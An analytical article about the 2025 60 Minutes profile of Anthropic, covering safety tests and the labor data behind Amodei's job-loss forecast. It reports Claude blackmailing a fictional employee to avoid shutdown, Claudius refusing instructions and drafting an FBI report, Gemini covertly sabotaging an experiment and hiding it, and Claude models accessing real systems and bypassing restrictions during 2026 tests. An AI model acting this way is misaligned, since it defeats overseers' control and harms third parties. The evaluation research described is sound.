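# Dario Amodei and Anthropic on CBS 60 Minutes (November 2025)

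## The broadcast and Amodei's case in it

60 Minutes is an American television newsmagazine that CBS has broadcast since 1968. On Sunday, November 16, 2025, it aired a profile of Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nichole Marks produced the segment, according to Yidio's *60 Minutes Season 58 Episode 8* (2025), and it ran between a report on President Trump's pardon of the founder of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and one on chess boxing. Paramount+, which streams the program, billed the segment as a look at "what goes into testing Anthropic's AI."

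The correspondent was Anderson Cooper, who anchors a nightly news program on CNN. He has also reported for 60 Minutes since the 2006–07 season under an agreement between CNN and CBS, according to the biography accompanying CBS News' *Why Anthropic's CEO spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers*.

Amodei, then 42, had been a senior research scientist at Google Brain and later vice president of research at OpenAI. There he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which hosted him for a public interview. He left OpenAI with six other employees, including his sister Daniela, and they started Anthropic in 2021. They said they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

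Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of AI models that read and write text and computer code. People use Claude as a chatbot, which answers questions, or as an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email.

By November 2025 Anthropic was worth $183 billion and had more than 2,000 employees. About 80% of its revenue came from the roughly 300,000 businesses that used Claude. It was not yet profitable, but Quartz cited a Wall Street Journal report that it was on pace to turn a profit in 2028, well ahead of OpenAI. Rogelberg's Fortune article *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026) gave the company's value as $380 billion in February 2026, and by June Bloomberg was calling a film about it *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026).

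Anthropic's customer base bears on the dispute over Amodei's motives because a company that sells mainly to other companies has a commercial interest in looking careful. Amodei more or less acknowledged this in January 2026, when he explained to Fortune why safety remained his highest priority: "Businesses value trust and reliability." Anthropic's good reputation is therefore weak evidence of good motives, though the commercial interest doesn't make the concern for safety insincere.

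The segment also came at an awkward time for Anthropic. In October, David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser, had accused Amodei of "fear-mongering." Days before the broadcast, the company reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to target about 30 organizations.

### The segment in order

Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, an automated summary of the video, gives the running order. Cooper opened with the company's valuation, its brand and the unflattering test results and incidents that it had made public. Amodei then talked about competition among AI developers and predicted that AI would become more intelligent than "most or all humans in most or all ways," a line that Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO* later quoted. The broadcast moved on to Anthropic's research, in which about 60 teams look for threats,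 build safeguards and study economic effects, and to customers' uses of Claude, from customer service to the analysis of medical research. Amodei repeated his forecast that AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. After the story of the split from OpenAI, he compared silence about AI's dangers with the conduct of cigarette and opioid companies. Cooper said that some people call Anthropic's caution "safety theater," a display that serves the company's image more than anyone's safety, and Amodei denied it. The first half ended with the "Dario Vision Quests," twice-monthly meetings at which Amodei talks to his staff about the good that AI could do.

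The second half was mostly interviews with Anthropic's researchers. Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, the group that tests each new Claude for dangerous abilities, said the team worries most about help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also showed Cooper a vending-machine business that Claude runs at a loss under the name Claudius. Joshua Batson, a research scientist, works on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from the activity inside it. He described a stress test, a situation contrived to see whether a model will misbehave, in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional employee. Amanda Askell, one of the company's in-house philosophers, talked about teaching Claude ethics and good character. Amodei returned to discuss the criminals and foreign hackers who had misused Claude, and said Anthropic had detected their operations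 and shut them down. In the last exchange, about regulation, Cooper pointed out that Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, and asked Amodei who had elected him to make such decisions.

CBS published a companion piece on the web, *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, with a video produced by Will Croxton. The piece covers the vending machine experiment in detail, including the role of Andon Labs, an outside AI safety firm.

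### How the argument fits together

Amodei made his case in steps spread across the interview, and some of them are clearer in what he has said and written elsewhere.

Amodei's case starts from his long-held belief that AI will become very capable. In a 2023 interview that Rogelberg quotes, he said that around the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI came to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, with almost no end in sight. The group also believed that computing power alone was not enough and that models needed "alignment or safety," meaning work to make them do what people intend. Anthropic grew out of these two beliefs. The segment included some evidence for the first. Anthropic's researchers had found that customers increasingly hand whole tasks to Claude where they once asked it for help, and Claude was helping to write 90% of the company's own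 code.

Amodei next argues that the makers of such systems cannot foresee everything that will go wrong. Rogelberg summarizes his general picture of the dangers as a sequence that starts with bias and misinformation now, moves to harmful information that draws on advanced science and engineering, and ends with systems so autonomous that people lose control of them. "The more autonomy we give these systems… the more we can worry," Amodei told Cooper. But he doesn't claim to know what particular form a failure will take or when it will come. Graham's team faces the same uncertainty, so it runs as many "weird experiments" as it can and watches what happens. This is reasonable if nobody has a theory good enough to predict the results.

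Amodei then argues that AI companies must disclose the dangers they find in their models, even when the findings embarrass them. Otherwise they would be repeating the conduct of cigarette and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and kept quiet. This explains why a company would let a television crew film its researchers describing blackmail by its product. Amodei had already defended the practice in a June 2025 opinion article for The New York Times, excerpted by OODAloop. There he compared an extreme test of Claude to an aircraft manufacturer's wind tunnel tests, in which engineers put a plane under unusual stress to find faults early.

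Amodei concluded that Anthropic should build powerful AI, test it hard and publish what it learns. "I think it is an experiment," he said of AI development, and described Anthropic as "trying to put bumpers or guardrails on that experiment."

The comparison with tobacco supports only part of this. It gives Anthropic a reason to disclose what it knows, but not a reason to build the product. A cigarette company that had published its own research in the 1950s would have behaved better than the real ones did, but it would still have been selling cigarettes. The cases also differ because the tobacco companies kept quiet about harm that was already happening to their customers, whereas many of Amodei's warnings are forecasts. He conceded to Cooper that some of what Anthropic says "can be verified now" and some "will depend on the future."

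To justify building powerful AI as well as disclosing its risks, Amodei needs to believe that it is coming whatever Anthropic does. If it is, the only open question is whether careful companies are among the leaders. He seems to believe this. In January 2026 he published a long essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describes humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable." A reader who doesn't think powerful AI is inevitable will see Anthropic as one more competitor speeding up the race.

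His position has since shifted in emphasis, or at least become blunter. When he returned to CBS in September 2026, for Sunday Morning, he said "We need to slow down," and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. The second remark turns the tobacco comparison into an accusation against his own industry. The first is harder to reconcile with inevitability, since nobody can slow down something whose pace is fixed. His call to slow down is consistent with inevitability if no single company can slow the race alone but governments, or all the companies jointly, could. That reading fits the remedies in the January essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) lists as training models on a written "constitution" of values and principles, diagnosing problems, monitoring models constantly, sharing findings publicly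 and passing laws to address the risks.

### The "compressed 21st century"

Amodei's other reason for building AI is the benefit he expects. He has said that AI could help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and even double the human lifespan. He calls this "the compressed 21st century." He told Cooper that once AI systems are good enough to work with the best human scientists, medical research might go ten times as fast, and progress that would have taken the whole century might take five or ten years. These figures are roughly consistent, since about 75 years of the century were left in 2025, and 75 years of progress at ten times the normal rate would take seven or eight years.

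Amodei expressed this hope as a question ("could we get 10 times the rate of progress"). The hope depends on a shortage of scientific talent being the main limit on medical progress. That may be true of some problems, but clinical trials also take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients do, and smarter scientists can shorten that wait only so far.

The benefits and risks of AI are also harder to separate than the segment's two halves suggest. Graham told Cooper that a model able to help make a biological weapon usually has the same capabilities needed to help make vaccines and speed up the development of treatments. If he is right, a developer cannot remove the dangerous knowledge without losing some of the medical benefit. To keep the full benefit, it has to build the capability and then control who uses it and for what, which is why so much of Amodei's case rests on testing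 and safeguards.

### Audience and press coverage

About 11.03 million people watched the episode, according to the ratings site The TV Ratings Guide (2025). The program's average for the 2024–25 season was well below that, at 8.32 million, a figure Awful Announcing (2026) took from a media reporter for The Guardian. The difference probably had more to do with football than with interest in AI. CBS had shown a professional game just before, to an audience of 34.29 million, and many of those viewers probably left the television on. By contrast, an episode in January 2026 that competed with a football playoff on another network drew only 4.9 million. The November figure covers the whole hour, so the audience for the Anthropic segment may have been larger or smaller.

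CBS promoted the segment as a story about risk. In its advance notice, *Anthropic*, CBS News promised a conversation about "the potential dangers of AI." It titled the video of the segment *Anthropic knows AI comes with risks* and followed the title with "What it says it's doing to try to mitigate them."

Other outlets focused on power and jobs. Fortune, which first ran Rogelberg's story the day after the broadcast, took its headline from Amodei's statement that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. Quartz chose the same line and added the job-loss forecast. Tech.co highlighted his worry that AI would affect jobs broadly and faster than earlier technologies had. Three days after the broadcast, the libertarian magazine Reason published *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), which attacked both the forecast and the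 call for regulation. Fortune, Quartz and Reason all left out the compressed 21st century, so people who learned about the interview from their coverage saw the warnings but not the hoped-for benefits that are supposed to justify the risk.

Critics of Amodei's case also disagree with each other. Some, including Reason and Sacks, say he exaggerates the dangers of AI because alarm helps Anthropic's business and leads to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Others say Anthropic does not act on its own warnings. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says the company has always fallen short on preventing human harm and has focused on distant catastrophes while neglecting the damage chatbots can do today.

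Some of this dispute is about motives, which outsiders can't verify, but three parts of it are open to evidence or argument. The first is the safety tests. If they are mostly staged, the charge of exaggeration is stronger, and if they reveal real dangers, Anthropic has to explain why it keeps selling the product. The second is the job-loss forecast, which has numbers and a deadline and so can be compared with labor statistics. The third is who should hold the power that Amodei is uncomfortable leaving with a few companies, and whether the regulation he favors would take any of it away from Anthropic.

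## What the safety tests on screen show

Amodei answered the charge of "safety theater" by separating what people can verify now from what depends on the future, and added that "we're calling it as best we can." Reason called this equivocation, but the distinction is useful. Claude's threat to a fictional employee is a fact about a model, and other researchers can rerun the test, while the idea that a later Claude might threaten a real person is a forecast. Most of the tests in the segment are good evidence for claims that people can verify now, but much weaker evidence for forecasts.

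### The blackmail test

Anthropic's researchers set Claude up as an email assistant at an invented company, SummitBridge. The emails showed that someone was about to shut Claude down, that only an employee named Kyle could prevent it, and that Kyle was having an affair with a co-worker. Claude told Kyle to cancel the "system wipe" within five minutes or it would send evidence of the affair to the entire board.

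The scenario comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment," its term for an AI agent pursuing its own aims against its instructions. Anthropic told CBS News that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios. Rates were much lower for other versions of Claude in other versions of the test, so a figure like 96% depends on the scenario as much as on the model.

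The scenario left Claude few options because its designers had removed the others. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that if a model tried to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line to its instructions saying the executive was on a plane. They kept removing options until the harmful one looked best. Lynch wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks.

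A test built this way can show that a behavior is possible. A single transcript of a threat is enough to disprove a company's claim that its model never threatens anyone, however hard the testers pushed. But the test can't show how often the behavior occurs in use, because very few of the situations in which people use Claude involve an affair and a five-minute deadline. Researchers would need a fair sample of those situations to measure how often it occurs.

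Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming," meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes until one of them, Herbert Terrace, reviewed the recordings and found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the chimp. Summerfield and colleagues argued that scheming research also relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attributes beliefs and desires to models in ways the results don't justify.

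The missing controls matter most for the blackmail test. A model given a strong goal and conflicting information might simply be following instructions badly. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

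Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the blackmail study, replied that Anthropic had prominently described it as a stress test that did not represent normal usage. Lynch pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His point answers the accusation that the researchers told Claude to commit blackmail, but it doesn't show how common such behavior is. The critics wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously, which David Sacks left out when he cited their paper as proof that the tests were designed to grab headlines.

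Later work addressed some of the criticism. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each new scenario 20 times per model and published the margins of error. In one scenario, an AI agent in a simulated laboratory had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. None of the five Claude models interfered covertly, but Claude Opus 4.6 intervened without permission in 13 runs and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warned against ranking models by these rates because they had deliberately searched for failures. Gemini also said it suspected it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs, which makes it hard to know how it would behave outside a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues studied four leading models, including Claude, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation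 Case-Study* and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

### What the researchers meant by "panic"

Joshua Batson's team looked inside Claude for the cause of the blackmail. When Claude recognized that it was about to be shut down, the team saw patterns of activity that they identified as panic. This activity is a very large set of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and it is hard to justify using a human word like "panic" for part of it.

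*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which Batson co-authored, described one way to do this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about a character who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This left a distinctive numerical pattern for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm."

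Such a pattern might still track something superficial, such as vocabulary, so the team tested it on prompts that were identical except for a number. In these prompts, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol. As the dose rose toward life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

A more demanding test is to change the pattern and see whether the behavior changes too. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes doing this in a version of the blackmail test. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. With a very strong "anger" pattern, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage.

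These results make Batson's explanation more credible, because they show that a pattern with an emotional label can help cause blackmail. They don't confirm the reading of "panic" that CBS reported. The "desperate" pattern also became active when the model read pleading emails from the man having the affair, so such a pattern may represent another character's emotion. The pattern is stronger evidence about Claude when it becomes more active while Claude writes its own reply, as it did in the 2026 experiment.

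CBS said that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings," but Anthropic's researchers say their findings don't settle whether language models feel anything or have subjective experiences. The headline of *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, columnist Ross Douthat's New York Times interview with Amodei, quotes him as saying "We Don't Know if the Models Are Conscious."

### The fix

CBS also reported that Anthropic had made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested. Six months later, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which traced the problem mainly to a gap in training. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of Claude acting through tools such as email. The researchers think that in the blackmail test Claude treated its instructions as the opening of a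 dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in science fiction often do. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when they gave the AI a name other than Claude.

This explanation partly supports Summerfield and colleagues, who had compared a model to an actor playing a gangster. But it isn't entirely reassuring, because an AI agent playing a villain still sends real emails if it is connected to a real account.

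The team first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations. Misconduct across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. A different set, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, did as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The advice followed the values that *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out for the model.

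Training a model on near-copies of the test can lower its misbehavior score without making it behave much better elsewhere, and researchers then lose a way to detect the misbehavior. Anthropic used such training on two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on blackmail, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

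The claim on CBS was roughly right about the test but weak evidence that Anthropic had solved the underlying problem. CBS didn't say which model Anthropic had retested. If it was Sonnet 4.5, viewers had less reason to feel reassured than they might have thought. Opus 4.5 later scored 0% without that kind of training, but Kutasov and colleagues say that even this result does not guarantee safety. Their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

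### Claudius and the vending machines

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a version of Claude, called Claudius, the job of running office vending machines. Unlike the blackmail test, this experiment was not designed to produce one particular failure. Employees asked for products over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and Claudius found suppliers and negotiated prices. People reviewed its purchases and did the physical work.

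Logan Graham told Cooper that Claudius had lost quite a bit of money because employees kept scamming it. One employee got $200 out of it by saying Claudius had promised a discount. Anthropic and Andon Labs then added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash to keep prices up. Claudius also told an employee to look for it on the eighth floor, where it would be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Graham said he didn't know why it told the employee this.

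The FBI incident that gave the CBS News companion piece its title took place in a simulation before the shop opened. After ten days without a sale, Claudius decided to close the business, but its account was still being charged a $2 fee. It drafted an email to the FBI's Cyber Crimes Division reporting an "automated cyber financial crime" and refused instructions to carry on. Nobody received the email. Graham remarked that Claudius "has a sense of moral responsibility," the sort of language Summerfield and colleagues object to. A simpler explanation is that the model misread a routine charge as theft and kept acting on that error.

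Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published a month after the broadcast, reported that newer models, better tools and revised instructions had largely eliminated the shop's loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered customers. The AI chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic suggested that the shop may have made money in spite of the AI chief executive.

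Claudius was still easy to fool. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract locking in a January price for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. By the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues were describing the shop as profitable. A single shop whose customers enjoyed tricking Claudius can't establish a general failure rate for AI agents. But it shows ordinary errors that cost real money, and viewers could judge those errors without any theory of scheming.

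### Weapons and hackers

The Frontier Red Team's main worry is that a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and this risk is harder to show on television. Vaccine developers and weapon makers both need to know how a germ infects people and how to grow it, so a model's correct answers to biology questions don't show whether it would enable an amateur to make a weapon.

A trial with people addresses that question more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence against the more alarming claims about the models of mid-2025, the generation just before the broadcast. It doesn't rule out some benefit from AI, and it is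 weak evidence about experts or the much stronger models of late 2026.

Hackers had already misused Claude. Just before the broadcast, Anthropic disclosed a China-linked campaign that CBS News described as spying on foreign governments and companies. In August 2025, Anthropic had also disclosed that criminals and North Korea had misused Claude.

Some outsiders distrusted the report on the Chinese campaign, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He charged that it served regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage. The report embarrassed Anthropic, since its safeguards had failed to stop the hackers at first, but it also advertised Claude's capabilities. The accounts of the attack and its detection both came from Anthropic, which can count the operations it caught but not those it missed.

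### Self-policing in 2026

In July 2026, the testing caused harm outside the laboratory. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

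To check whether the models had acted this way because they thought they were in an exercise, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. This is better evidence about real-world behavior than the blackmail test, although the model had been instructed to attack something. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but thought they were unlikely in ordinary use. It noted that the models had never tried to hide evidence and had sometimes tried to stop.

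On October 9 the company published further cases, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact," and it briefed the White House and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

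Anthropic did not name the organizations, but Fortune and The Business Times reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable." A company that was only pretending to be cautious would have little reason to publish such a list. But the delay was a monitoring failure, and it happened in Anthropic's own tests, where monitoring should be easiest.

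Later that month the evaluation group METR published an outside review of Anthropic's August risk report, which had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

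Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither, which counts in its favor. But the review was fairly light and relied only on the company's own internal report. METR had much fuller access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in that study, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the evidence behind those conclusions on trust.

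## The job-loss forecast and the labor data

Outsiders can check Amodei's forecast about jobs without Anthropic's cooperation, because the US government publishes employment figures every month. But they need to know what he forecast, and later accounts have made that less clear.

### The wording

Amodei first made the forecast in an interview that Axios published on May 28, 2025. He said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and "spike unemployment to 10-20%." Axios listed technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026), he stood by the same numbers on 60 Minutes and gave entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts as examples. Two later summaries, Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both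 walking back their AI jobs* (2026) and The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, left out "entry-level," which broadened the claim to all white-collar jobs.

The unemployment figure is the easiest part to check. The job losses are harder because official statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs and Amodei didn't say whether new jobs would offset the lost ones. His one to five years run from May 2026 to May 2030 if counted from the Axios interview, or from November 2026 to November 2030 if counted from the broadcast. Both early dates have passed without the fastest version of the forecast coming true, but nobody can judge the slowest version until 2030.

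Amodei used the word "could" and gave no probability, so his forecast is really a warning, and low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly disprove it. He told Bloomberg's Emily Chang, in an interview transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that he had always meant it as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be." Axios had already described mass joblessness as only "one very possible scenario" in his mind, so he didn't invent this hedge afterward. He also told Axios that skeptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That is a fair question, because people sensibly prepare for disasters that probably won't happen. But how much they should spend on preparing depends on the probability, which Amodei didn't give.

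In November 2026, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics data in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.03%, which implies a labor force of about 171 million people working or looking for work. At 10% unemployment, the low end of Amodei's range, 17.1 million people would be out of work, about 10 million more than in November 2026. At 20%, the high end, 34.2 million would be out of work, about 27 million more.

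Reason wrote that unemployment was last this high in the Great Depression, which is true only of the upper end of the forecast. The US rate reached 10% in 1982, 2009 and 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. If it reaches 10% again before 2030, economists will still have to determine whether AI caused it.

### Would new work replace the old?

Amodei expects so much damage because AI affects many occupations at once and is improving faster than earlier technologies did. Anthropic's research in May 2025 showed that people who used AI at work did so mainly for help with their jobs, but Amodei expected companies to move toward having AI do the job instead, perhaps within "a couple of years or less." Axios reported that he and others feared companies would stop opening new positions, then stop filling vacant ones, and finally replace the workers they had. If they are right, the first sign would be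 weak hiring, with layoffs coming later.

Reason's main objection was that such fears rest on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. In fact, cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things, which other workers have to make. Reason quoted the economist Art Carden, who said that farming's share of American workers fell from about 80% to about 2% in the twentieth century. (The share in 1900 was nearer 40%, but his point still holds.) Farm workers' children found jobs in factories and offices, and average incomes rose enormously.

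The objection works against the view that the total amount of work is fixed, which Amodei doesn't seem to hold. He told Axios that the economy might grow by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no jobs. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans," a phrase Lichtenberg quotes. A tractor could replace a farmhand but couldn't take the factory job the farmhand moved to. If AI can learn the new jobs as quickly as people can, the amount of work can grow without creating more work for people.

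This answer depends on how general a substitute AI is. If AI can do most office tasks but not all, people still have work to move into, and history is a better guide than Amodei allows. But history is less reassuring about timing, because the move out of farming took generations and his forecast covers five years at most.

Reason also quoted Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Atkinson said that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn." Churn is the movement of people out of jobs and into others. Five years is about 260 weeks, so by Atkinson's figure the losses would add about 2% to normal departures.

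But turnover and net job loss are different quantities. If 20 people leave an office of 100 in a year and the office hires 20 replacements, turnover is 20 and the number of jobs hasn't changed. If the office abolishes those 20 positions instead, the same number of people leave but there are 20 fewer jobs. Atkinson's comparison shows that the labor market can move a lot of people quickly when there are jobs for them to go to, but he and Amodei disagree about whether those jobs would exist.

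Net job growth is a better yardstick. Employers added a net total of about 760,000 jobs in the year to November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's monthly data. At that pace, the economy would take about 13 years to add 10 million jobs, the number it would have to lose for unemployment to reach 10%. Atkinson's comparison also addresses only how many jobs would disappear, not the unemployment part of the forecast.

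### The national figures

Unemployment fell in the year after the broadcast, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Economists disagree about how to read the fall in unemployment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, said the rate had fallen for the wrong reason, because people had left the labor force. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a graduate who gives up looking is no longer counted. Guy Berger thought that much of the coverage had wrongly dismissed the fall and that the labor force was probably not shrinking yet. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*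 (2026), said that with almost no net immigration the country needs few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising.

This dispute has limited bearing on Amodei's forecast. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8% over the year. If everyone behind that fall still wanted a job, and statisticians counted them all as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be only about 5%.

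Low unemployment could still hide job losses in particular occupations. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for such losses by tracking how workers are spread across occupations. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the most exposed occupations should be losing workers. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they described a labor market that had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their key findings, reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), showed that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but the change began before AI was in wide use. Exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment. Rogelberg reported that the lab had still found no significant change as of May 2026.

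Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. He found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He argued that this was because AI's abilities are uneven. He found no job in the Labor Department's database of occupations whose tasks Claude handled in full, and complex work still needed people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

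McCrory's analysis is more believable because he contradicted his own chief executive, but a company that sells AI to employers also benefits from news that AI isn't putting people out of work. His method also leaves out new graduates who have never found a job, because surveys assign unemployed people to an occupation by the last job they held. McCrory noted that hiring of young people had slowed in highly exposed jobs.

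### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025. The latest version uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI can affect, and compares employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

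Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been with the growth seen in the other groups. This shortfall, the study's headline figure, had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job loss across the economy.

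The gap came from hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them, but firms hired fewer young workers for those jobs. Axios had said the trouble would start this way. The drop in hiring also weakens Reason's point that job losses have been falling as a share of employment for 30 years, because a measure of lost jobs leaves out people who were never hired.

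Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is bigger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Differences in education cast even more doubt on AI as the cause. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut that to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

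Perhaps something other than AI is hurting young graduates, such as the general slowdown in hiring. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. AI is good at written, standardized knowledge, which is what colleges teach, so an occupation full of graduates may be in trouble because AI can do its work. The study has some evidence for this, since young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and not where they use it to assist with them. Interest rates don't obviously explain that pattern, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

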